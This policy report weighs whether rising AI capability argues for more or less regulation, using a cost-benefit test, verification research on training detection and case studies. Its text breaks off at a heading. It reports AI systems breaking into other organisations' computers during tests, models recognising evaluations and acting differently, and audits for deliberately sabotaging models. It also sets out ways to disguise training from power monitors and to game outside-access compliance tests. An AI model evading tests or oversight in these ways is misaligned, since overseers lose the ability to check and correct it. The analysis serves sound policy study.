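# When rising AI capability argues for less regulation, and when it argues for more

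## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

AI regulation means the binding rules that public authorities apply to companies that develop artificial intelligence and to the people and firms that use it. Most of it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and laws on the largest developers took effect in California and New York in 2026. Over the same years, AI systems improved faster than the authorities' means of checking them. Most people in the debate accept this but disagree about what follows from it.

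Some conclude that governments should attempt less. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) argues this in *Regulating AI Development* on the grounds that no outsider can verify what a developer is training. Jake Taylor (2026), who set up the US government's centre for testing AI, starts from the same problem in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* but concludes that governments should do more. Taylor writes that capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not, and therefore wants the centre to publish its tests and Congress to pay for government evaluators who work alongside the developers' own teams. The heads of three leading developers also want more oversight than exists now. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. Constantin (2026) found in *AI's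 biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three plans include independent testing.

Both conclusions can be sound, but for different rules. We can know that regulators have fallen behind without knowing whether a given rule still prevents any harm, how much harm is at stake, or what burdens the rule imposes.

### What a regulator does

In this report, a regulatory intervention is any binding act of a public authority on AI developers or users, such as a test, a licence, a reporting duty, a fine or an order to stop. For each of these, the regulator writes a rule, looks for breaches and dangerous faults, has the faults corrected, and penalises whoever broke the rule. Its enforcement capacity is the staff, money, expertise, access and legal powers it has for this work. The detection rate, p, is the share of violations or dangerous faults that the regulator finds. The correction rate,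 c, is the share of those detected faults that someone corrects before they cause harm. Penalties work through people's expectations, so their effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance that the regulator catches a violator times the penalty. A $1 million fine with a 5% chance of detection is an expected penalty of $50,000.

More capable systems can make every part of this work harder, starting with writing the rule. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Michael Parekh's *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026), summarising reporting by The New York Times, describes a case that the Act does not clearly cover as a result. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the Act largely exempts research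 and testing before release in Europe.

Detection suffers because a test is informative only if the system behaves the same way during the test as it does elsewhere. Some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Developers also control much of the information that an outside examiner would need, according to CADE's summary of the same review, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The Hugging Face case illustrates the difficulty. By Taylor's account, Hugging Face noticed the intruder and shut it out, and OpenAI needed another five days to work out that its own test was the source. A regulator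 with less information than OpenAI would probably not have been quicker, and the Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people.

Whether a developer can correct a model depends on who holds it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. Timing also matters. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the harms of the summer of 2026 arose during development and testing, before any customer had access. Even a thorough inspection at release would have come too late to prevent them.

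When the probability of detection, p, falls, the expected penalty also falls unless the fine goes up. Penalties also apply only within the regulator's jurisdiction.

Better AI may help the regulator too. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expect manual oversight to fail at the scale at which AI operates and think that automated oversight may become necessary, despite its risks. So p need not fall just because models improve, since it depends on the tools the regulator has.

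### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem of when to regulate a technology is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what later writers call the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). A United Nations scientific panel raised the same problem with governments in July 2026, in a release reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has gone.

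Writers on both sides use the dilemma. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, stress how little lawmakers know early on. They argue that good policy comes from experience, and that lawmakers who act at once cut the period of learning short. Kolt and his co-authors stress that control is lost later. They argue that the case for forceful intervention may weaken over time, much as closing a border does the most good before an epidemic has spread, when officials know least about it. Some history also counts against waiting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that calls for more evidence served to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. It proposes making evidence-gathering the first aim of regulation.

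One reply to both camps is that governments can revise their decisions. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) argues that rules are human acts and people can change them. Collingridge similarly advised keeping options open, though his advice concerned technology as much as law, and he preferred technologies whose errors people can still correct. The need for correctable errors limits how far this reply applies to AI. A legislature can revise a reporting duty every year, and a developer can withdraw a model that it hosts. But if a government permits the release of a model's weights, reversing that decision later does not remove the copies already in circulation.

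### Futility, inefficiency and perversity

"The regulator cannot keep up, so drop the rule" can stand for several different claims. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted the standard objections to reform since the French Revolution into three theses. The perversity thesis is that a reform produces the opposite of its intended effect. The futility thesis is that it changes nothing below the surface. The jeopardy thesis is that it might work but endangers some earlier, valued achievement. Hirschman also mentioned a more moderate objection, that a change is feasible and even desirable but carries unacceptable costs. He thought this objection was less persuasive in public because people have to compare very different kinds of benefit and cost to assess it.

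Two of these objections matter most in AI policy. The futility argument is that a rule should go because it does not change what happens. The inefficiency argument is that a rule should go because it costs more than the harm it prevents. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology gives an example of inefficiency from American trucking. Truckers who stop on the roadside must set out warning triangles, which made sense when every truck had a driver. A driverless truck might have to carry a paid passenger to do this. The rule would not be futile, because the triangles would still make the truck easier to see, but that small benefit would now require paying someone's wage.

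Claims that a rule is futile and claims that it is inefficient are refuted by different evidence and call for different fixes. One clear case in which the rule changed a developer's conduct in a way that mattered is enough to refute a claim of strict futility, but answering a claim of inefficiency requires an estimate of the rule's benefits and costs. If a rule is futile because nobody enforces it, hiring more staff may fix it. More inspectors would only add to the expense of a rule that already costs too much, so the fix there is a cheaper way to reach the same goal. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) takes the second approach, keeping goals such as investor protection while dropping requirements that predate advanced AI and no longer fit it.

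Perversity is a stronger claim than either, and Hirschman observed that it is hard to argue alongside futility, because a rule cannot both do nothing and do damage. Koonin comes close to combining the two by calling some approaches "not merely futile but counterproductive". The two claims are consistent if they apply to different parties. For example, a treaty might have no effect on a hostile state's laboratories but slow down their competitors.

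Applying one of Hirschman's labels to an argument does not refute it. A New York Review of Books summary of his 1991 book on the subject describes the stock objections as mechanical and often wrong, which means some could be right. Hirschman also noted that progressives use the same arguments when they are out of power.

### The test

A rule is worth having when

**e × H > K**

H is the expected yearly harm without the rule, calculated as the probability of harm times its size. The prevented share, e, is the fraction of H that the rule prevents by deterring bad conduct and correcting faults. K is the yearly cost of the rule in compliance, delay and administration. If the rule deterred nobody, and the faults it caught were as harmful on average as those it missed, e would equal p × c. For example, a regulator that finds 40% of dangerous faults (p) and has half of those corrected in time (c)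 prevents 20% of the harm, plus whatever the rule prevents through deterrence.

In these terms, futility means that e is close to zero, perversity means that e is negative, and inefficiency means that e is positive but e × H is smaller than K. Greater capability can affect the test in four ways.

| What changes as AI improves | How it could happen | What it argues for |
|---|---|---|
| e falls | Faults become harder to find, or harder to correct in time | Less regulation, on grounds of futility |
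| K rises | Tests take longer, or a delay holds back a more valuable product | Less regulation, on grounds of inefficiency |
| H rises | Systems can do more damage, or more people can misuse them | More regulation |
| H falls | Systems become more reliable, or society withstands their failures better | Less regulation, because there is less to prevent |

Several of these changes can happen at once, and the result then depends on their sizes. In an invented example, a rule targets an accident that would cost $10 billion and has a one-in-fifty chance of happening in any year, so H is $200 million. If the rule prevents 15% of that harm, it saves $30 million a year and, at a cost of $12 million, is well worth having. If better models then make faults so hard to find that e drops to 5%, the saving shrinks to $10 million and the rule fails the test. But if the same improvement also raises the chance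 of the accident to one in ten, H becomes $1 billion and the saving becomes $50 million, so the rule is worth more than before even though it prevents only a third as large a share of the harm.

This is why "enforcement is getting worse" is an incomplete argument. A rule breaks even when e, the share of harm it prevents, equals K divided by H, which falls from 6% at the start of the example to 1.2% at the end. As the potential harm grows, a rule can prevent a smaller share of it and still break even. But a rule whose e is zero prevents nothing, however large the harm, so it matters a great deal whether a critic has shown that e is low or that it is zero.

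When a government chooses between a stricter and a looser version of a rule, the test compares the additional harm that the stricter version prevents with its additional cost. It may find that the rule is worth keeping but not worth tightening.

None of the quantities is easy to measure. H is the hardest, because for the gravest accidents it is a very small probability multiplied by a very large loss, and nobody knows either well. Hirschman's remark about comparing unlike things applies here. Even with rough figures, though, the test can show where people disagree. Two people who differ over a licensing rule may find that they agree about e and K but that their estimates of H differ by a factor of 10,000.

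### AI and its rules in December 2026

AI systems now do original research and carry out long tasks on their own. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that a computer can check. In the same months, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and by September developers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites two studies in which the capabilities of the leading models doubled about every four months from 2024. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the company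 "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

Rules on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, mainly require developers to disclose information. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the American rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Illinois will soon require independent audits, and California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. A federal executive order of June 2026 invites developers to share models with government evaluators and rules out mandatory licensing. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and lifted the restriction within weeks. The EU's AI Act goes further on paper,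 with binding duties across many uses of AI. The Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though the EU has postponed some of the rules for high-risk uses. Both the US and the EU are considering further changes.

### The order of the steps

Anyone judging a claim about one of these rules should first establish whether the argument is about futility or inefficiency, since the two need different evidence. They should then estimate e from what the regulator can detect and correct, and from whether even weak enforcement changes how developers behave. Because such estimates are uncertain, it helps to compare them with the record of regulators in other fields who faced industries better informed and better funded than they were. Next, they should estimate the cost of the rule, K, and the harm at stake, H,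 both today and after the systems have improved further. Finally, before deciding whether to tighten or loosen the rule, they should check whether a different instrument, such as liability or greater resilience, would prevent more of the harm for the same money.

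## First step: identify which argument for doing less is being made

Three arguments for doing less recur in the AI debate: that nobody can verify limits on AI development, that limits on access to AI gain too little time to justify them, and that AI agents will let people settle by private agreement what governments now regulate. Each applies to different rules, and the versions below all come from people who support other kinds of regulation. When one is cited against a particular rule, readers should check whether its author would keep that rule. A fourth argument, based on the drawbacks of delay and human review, belongs with the estimate of K.

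### The argument that nobody can verify limits

Koonin reasons as follows:

1. Governments can enforce a limit on AI development only if they can see who is breaking it, and training a model leaves nothing distinctive to see.
2. States break agreements once compliance becomes expensive, and giving up advanced AI would cost them military as well as economic strength.
3. The benefits of AI in medicine, farming, education and science reach so many people that no government could hold development back for long.
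4. Therefore governments should stop trying to prevent capable AI. They should influence who develops it and how openly, and prepare for its misuse.

He thinks AI is harder to detect than a nuclear or biological weapons programme, because the chips are on open sale, the methods are published, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. A nuclear programme needs enrichment plants and scarce materials that satellites and inspectors can find. A biological weapons programme is harder to spot, but companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

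The argument applies to rules that try to control which capable models are built: a worldwide cap on training, a comprehensive treaty, or a law requiring government approval before each model's release. Koonin also argues against pre-release approval on the grounds that general-purpose models carry too wide a range of risks for a formal test to cover. He thinks a developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model.

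He accepts rules on the use of AI in areas such as hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and policing, and considers them workable. He also wants the United States to require frontier developers to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. He sees merit in supervision like bank examination, in which officials stay in continuous contact with a company and can make it reduce a risk before a crisis. His main worry about such duties is that they could become "compliance theater". His paper therefore offers little support to opponents of disclosure laws such as California's SB 53.

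### Whether training leaves a trace

Koonin writes that a large model in training on a rented cluster is "indistinguishable from a weather-forecasting workload". Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a similar claim on a single chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power supply of an NVIDIA H200, a chip made for AI data centres, and took 930 five-second recordings while it trained models, ran finished ones or did unrelated computing. Using only the power draw, their software sorted the recordings into those three groups with 97% accuracy when tested on models absent from its training data. Training stands out because each step ends by updating the model's parameters, which doesn't happen when a finished model runs. During the update, the chip waits on its memory and draws less power.

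They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. For three of the disguises, a detector still caught at least 99% of the training without any earlier examples of that disguise. The fourth, which was the hardest to detect, mixed small, partial updates into long stretches of ordinary use. The detector caught 48–88% of that training, and adding a rule to look for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. All the tests were on one chip, with models much smaller than frontier models.

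Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in the power draw of the whole building rather than of individual chips. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less, so the building's power draw pulses. In simulations, a detector that follows the pulse as it drifts caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator can blur the pulse by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The strongest version of this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale trials, an operator hiding a run also needed 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model. The detector has not yet been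 tested in a real data centre, and other loads with a similar rhythm also set it off.

So training does leave a physical trace, but to read it, inspectors must know where the site is and have permission to install a meter there.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates these problems into four checks. An inspector has to check that developers' declarations are true, that the declared activity follows the rules, that nothing undeclared happens at known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. A violator will exploit the weakest check, so the whole system is only about as good as that one.

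Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could each cover all four checks. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. Governments could start on those three fairly soon, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The hardware is less ready, and Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get round it until researchers make substantial progress. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

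Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture the traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. The device is still a schematic design, and it would not address undeclared data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could do so after about five years of serious effort if they had the political will.

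### Finding hidden sites

Hidden sites are the hardest part, and they become harder to find as AI improves, because better algorithms and chips let a smaller site reach the same capability. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the size at which each detection method stops working. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 chip. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on such a small building in satellite images. At 1,000, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One image classifier cited in the paper found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. If the owner tries to hide it, even a site of 10,000 to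 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about tracking new chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The gap is larger for existing chips. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in one worldwide count, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for, which is more than enough for a hidden project.

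A government can do much better inside its own borders, where it can use data from electricity companies. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers installations of only 16 H100 chips, many of which could train one model together over the internet. Each installation draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power at night than during the day, so an installation with its own meter stands out. Utilities have already found loads of roughly this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites. The power company compared the electricity entering its lines with what its customers' meters recorded, used the gaps to locate the thieves, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

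A more careful violator would put the chips behind the meter of a large factory or office. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 chips in this way. Inspectors would have to visit sites at random, and the number of visits depends on how many sites the violator needs. If k out of N possible sites hold hidden chips, and every visit to such a site finds them, then the chance that n random visits all miss is about (1 − k/N)ⁿ. To push that chance below 5%, inspectors need about

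**n ≈ 3N / k**

visits. A training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations needs about 130 sites, so n is roughly 5,400 over the two years in which Parshall wants inspectors to find it, or 2,700 a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 sites, and the number of visits rises to about 24,000 a year, or 40,000 if the violator hides small installations inside very large hosts.

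The formula supports Koopmanschap and Barten's main finding that when the computation needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of ten, the inspectors' work grows nearly tenfold. But a government that inspects its own territory can find far smaller sites than one that relies on satellites. Parshall's figures assume honest grid data and leave out off-grid sites.

### How much of the argument survives

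Much of Koonin's argument still holds for hostile states. Such a state controls its own electricity data and decides who may enter its buildings, so p, the detection rate, could be very low for anything smaller than a large data centre. Better instruments would not settle the matter. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. The two governments differed over how much doubt they would accept, and inspections were also an opportunity to spy. AI has the same problem, because data that show whether a state trained a forbidden model may also show how fast it can mobilise its computers. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint", which is close to Koonin's point about defection. But Daley thinks rivals might agree to warn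 each other of large training runs, since neither would have to stop developing.

Koonin prefers narrow treaties where verification is easier, and his first example is autonomous weapons. But Harack and colleagues rank ease of verification in nearly the opposite order. They expect that after five years of effort, states could verify rules on data centres, but rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree, because the devices move around and armies keep them secret.

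The argument is much weaker against a domestic rule. A government can require data centres to register, read their meters and question their staff, and states' habit of breaking treaties hardly matters. AI's broad benefits are a good reason not to ban development, but a duty to report accidents would sacrifice almost none of them. Someone who uses Koonin's argument against a domestic rule therefore needs to show that developers would escape the rule by moving or by training in secret, or that foreign models would cause the same harm anyway. Either would bring e, the prevented share, close to zero.

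### The argument that limits on access buy only months

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They defended it in May 2026 in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology whose economic effects arrive only as fast as organisations can adopt it. Their target is nonproliferation, by which they mean policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build or distribute models and bans on open-weight ones. The argument is:

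1. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so what only the leading developers can do today will be widely available within months.
2. Governments that want to hold a capability back for longer must keep adding controls, until officials decide which models and research anyone may publish.
3. Such controls do damage of their own. They restrict people who have done nothing wrong, concentrate the market in a few companies, and leave society dependent on a single barrier.
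4. Resilience limits the damage whichever system it comes from.
5. Therefore governments should invest in resilience rather than nonproliferation.

Kapoor and Narayanan call the interventions they oppose "extraordinary", and give three marks by which to recognise one:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate rather than harm that has occurred.
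- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a company may not release a tool because a criminal could misuse it.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these three marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The examples cited include the American export controls on encryption, which the government later rolled back, and a bill that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The bill's first draft would have made any distribution of bomb-making instructions on the internet a crime. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

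California's SB 53 is fairly ordinary by these criteria, since a legislature passed it and it mainly requires disclosure. The Commerce Department's temporary suspension of Anthropic's newest models is closer to extraordinary, because the executive branch acted alone and the burden fell on the developer rather than on anyone who had misused a model.

Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They object only mildly to voluntary testing before release, which they think could give defenders time to prepare. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

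Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a broad range of resilience policies, all of which they would pursue however AI turns out. Some protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. Others build up the research and technical expertise that governments need, or prepare direct defences such as early-warning systems and the screening of DNA orders. Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about promoting competition through open-weight releases, which would help society adapt to ordinary AI but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

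Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders ran these tools on their own systems, to which they had better access than attackers did, and security improved. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were painful, with teenagers able to bring down leading shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

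The main weakness of the argument is that resilience also needs a capable state. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, describing American state capacity as "hobbled" by decades of procedure and the government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Supervising frontier developers involves a handful of companies, while resilience involves helping a great many hospitals, schools, power companies and small government offices, many of which cannot defend themselves now. Even the government's centre for testing AI, a single office, needs at least $84 million a year, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A fair comparison assumes the same state capacity for both policies, so if a weak state is a reason to expect little from licensing, it is also a reason to expect little from a resilience programme.

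A delay of a few months can also be useful. Suppose that a new model finds flaws in hospital software, that attackers who use it would do $100 million of damage a month, and that hospitals need three months to repair their systems. Releasing the model to everyone at once would lead to $300 million of damage, while giving it only to the hospitals' security teams for the first three months would keep the damage close to zero. But if the hospitals don't use that time to make repairs, the delay only postpones the damage. Delay and resilience therefore work best together. Similarly, Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold a capability back indefinitely, and would use verification to make sure that defenders understand new capabilities before they spread.

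The break-ins during developers' tests in the summer of 2026, which came after the second essay, also limit where the argument applies. A rule about such tests would restrict the party that caused the harm and respond to harm that has already happened. If a legislature passed it in the usual way, it would have none of the three marks. The incidents also give some support to resilience, since Hugging Face stopped the intruder itself.

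Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the test e × H > K. They think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events and no precise model. They prefer policies that are helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This is a serious objection to any rule justified only by the risk of a very rare disaster. A partial answer is to try the test with both low and high values of H. A reporting duty with a low K may pass at nearly all of them, while a licensing system may pass only at the highest.

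### The argument that AI agents can bargain instead

Both arguments so far depend on controls that fail or cost too much. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, gives a more optimistic reason for doing less. He suggests that capable AI could do some of the work that rules do now. His paper *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) starts from the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who studied how people deal with the side effects of each other's activities.

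Suppose a baker's machines keep a neighbour awake. Night work is worth $500 to the baker, the noise costs the neighbour $800, and soundproofing would cost $300. If the law gives the neighbour a right to quiet, the baker pays for soundproofing, because that is cheaper than giving up night work. If the law allows the noise, the neighbour can offer the baker, say, $400 to install soundproofing, and both are better off. Either way the noise stops, and the law determines only who pays.

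Now suppose that negotiating and writing the contract costs $600. The deal is worth only $500 to the neighbours together, since it avoids $800 of noise but requires $300 of soundproofing. If the law allows the noise, they make no deal and the noise continues. Economists call such expenses transaction costs, and they are a standard reason for regulation, because a rule can require the soundproofing that the neighbours could not arrange. But if AI agents cut the $600 to $5, the neighbours can arrange it themselves and the rule becomes mostly unnecessary.

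Krier generalises from cases like this:

1. When bargaining is cheap, people can settle side-effects by agreement, and they know their own needs better than a regulator does.
2. Governments regulate many side-effects because bargaining has been expensive.
3. Capable AI agents will make it cheap to find the people affected, negotiate with them, and check that everyone keeps to the deal.
4. Therefore private agreements can replace many of these rules.

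In one of his examples, a family whose child has asthma has an agent that sets a price for diesel trucks to enter their street. A delivery company's agent then pays or chooses another route, and the agents waive the price in an emergency. His other examples include building permits, smoking bans and sugar taxes.

None of these is a rule for AI developers. Krier would still have the state define property rights, enforce contracts and punish crime. He also accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen, and he thinks the state should prohibit actions that create catastrophic risks. His argument therefore doesn't support repealing safety rules for frontier models.

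Even for local side-effects, an agreement protects only the people who take part in it. Krier replies that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly. That would work where the residents can know about the factory in advance, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, which had no reason to negotiate with OpenAI over a test that was supposed to stay inside OpenAI's systems.

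People would also enter these bargains with unequal means. Krier notes that a poor farmer might accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs cash, and suggests public funding for basic agents, like that for public defenders. He leaves it to democratic politics to decide who holds which rights at the start. If homeowners block a building project by naming an absurd price, he proposes taxing them on that price and requiring them to compensate the people their veto harms. Only a public authority can impose such a tax on an unwilling owner, so part of the scheme replaces one form of regulation with another.

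Contracts also need enforcement. If a delivery company's agent agrees to a fee and the company refuses to pay, someone has to make it pay. Krier expects automated escrow to settle most cases cheaply, with a third party holding the money until both sides have met their obligations. But he regards courts as indispensable, so a state that relied on his scheme would still have to fund them.

It is also uncertain whether agents will make bargaining cheaper overall. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) predicts that they will lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also that they will cause congestion (for instance, if every applicant's agent applied for every job) and make prices less transparent. It treats the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. A city could gather evidence by letting agents negotiate over parking or noise in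 one district and comparing the results with a district that keeps the ordinary rules.

For each argument, the table lists the quantity it would change in the test, the rules it applies to, and the evidence that would refute it.

| Argument | What it changes | Rules it applies to | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koonin: nobody can verify limits on development | e is close to zero, because violators escape detection or foreign developers carry on; K is high if a limit holds back useful AI | Worldwide limits on training, comprehensive treaties, approval before release | Inspectors who reliably find undeclared training, including at small sites in uncooperative states |
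| Kapoor and Narayanan: limits on access buy only months | e is small and shrinks as capabilities spread; K rises as governments add controls | Licences to build or release models, bans on open-weight models | A delay that defenders used to prevent serious harm, at a lower cost than resilience alone |
| Krier: AI agents can bargain instead | H falls, because private agreements prevent harm without the rule | Rules on local side-effects such as noise, traffic and building | Trials in which agents fail to lower the total cost of bargaining, or in which the harm shifts to people outside the agreements |

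## Second step: estimate what the regulator can detect and correct

Nobody can count the faults that a regulator misses, so we have to estimate its detection rate, p, indirectly. A single failure shows only that p is below 100%, which is true of every regulator, but people who say that regulators cannot keep up with AI often point to one instead of estimating p. To judge a rule, we need at least a rough idea of whether the regulator finds, say, half of the dangerous faults or one in twenty, and some idea of why it doesn't find more. We need the same for the correction rate, c.

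### Ways to estimate the detection rate

The most direct way to estimate the detection rate is to plant faults and count how many the inspectors find. In a January 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers tested whether the company's pre-release audits would catch models they had trained to sabotage it. The audits could catch them, but these models were overt saboteurs, and a subtle one would be harder to find. Tests with planted faults tend to overstate the detection rate, because testers can plant only known kinds of fault. Small tests are also imprecise. If inspectors find all 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

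Another way is to send in a second team. If the second team finds n faults, and the regulator had already found m of them, then

**p ≈ m / n**

For example, if the second team finds 40 faults and the regulator had found 10 of those, p is about 25%. This estimate is too high if both teams overlook the same kinds of fault, which is likely if they use the same tests.

Both methods count faults, but the test e × H > K depends on harm. Suppose an industry has 100 minor faults that would each cost $100,000 and one major fault that would cost $100 million. A regulator that finds 90 of the minor faults and misses the major one has found 89% of the faults but only 8% of the harm. So it helps to make separate estimates for ordinary faults and for the most serious ones.

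### New York City's hiring law

A New York City law, much simpler than the rules for frontier models, shows how the second method works. Employers who use automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by race and sex, and must publish a summary of the results. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

In *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell candidates about the tool. The compliance rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the 391 had to publish anything. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Nobody can tell from a website with no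 audit whether the employer is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

The New York State Comptroller's auditors then examined the city department that enforces the law and published their findings in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls about these tools were misrouted. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real and included the department's one, p was about 1/17, or 6%, even among companies the department had reviewed.

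The auditors found many more cases than the department did at the same companies, so the department could have found them too. Its 6% detection rate is therefore weak evidence for the futility argument. Some of the remaining difficulty comes from the wording of the law, and legislators could fix that by making every employer declare whether it uses such a tool.

### What testers can see from outside

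Frontier models are harder to inspect than websites. A tester who can only send requests to a model and read its replies is limited first by the number of trials. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears once in 10,000 conversations. A tester has about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 conversations, and needs 30,000 for a 95% chance. Rarer faults need proportionally more trials, though a tester with more money can run more of them.

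More trials do not help with every rule. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a regulator with only outside access can keep every non-compliant provider out of a market, without also driving out compliant ones, only if any random mixture of failing models also fails (and the set of failing results includes its boundary). Many ordinary rules do not meet this condition. For example, a rule might require a model to be at least 70% accurate for men and at least 70% accurate for women. If one model scores 90% for men and 60% for women, and another scores the reverse, both fail. But a provider who answers each request with one of the two at random, with equal chance, will average 75% for both groups and pass.

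The regulator could fail every provider whose results look like this, but it would then also fail an honest provider whose single model scores 75% for both groups. An inspector who could see which model answered each request could tell the honest provider apart from the others. Rules that set several requirements at once are especially prone to this problem, and Singh and colleagues point out that regulators often write such rules.

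### Models that recognise a test

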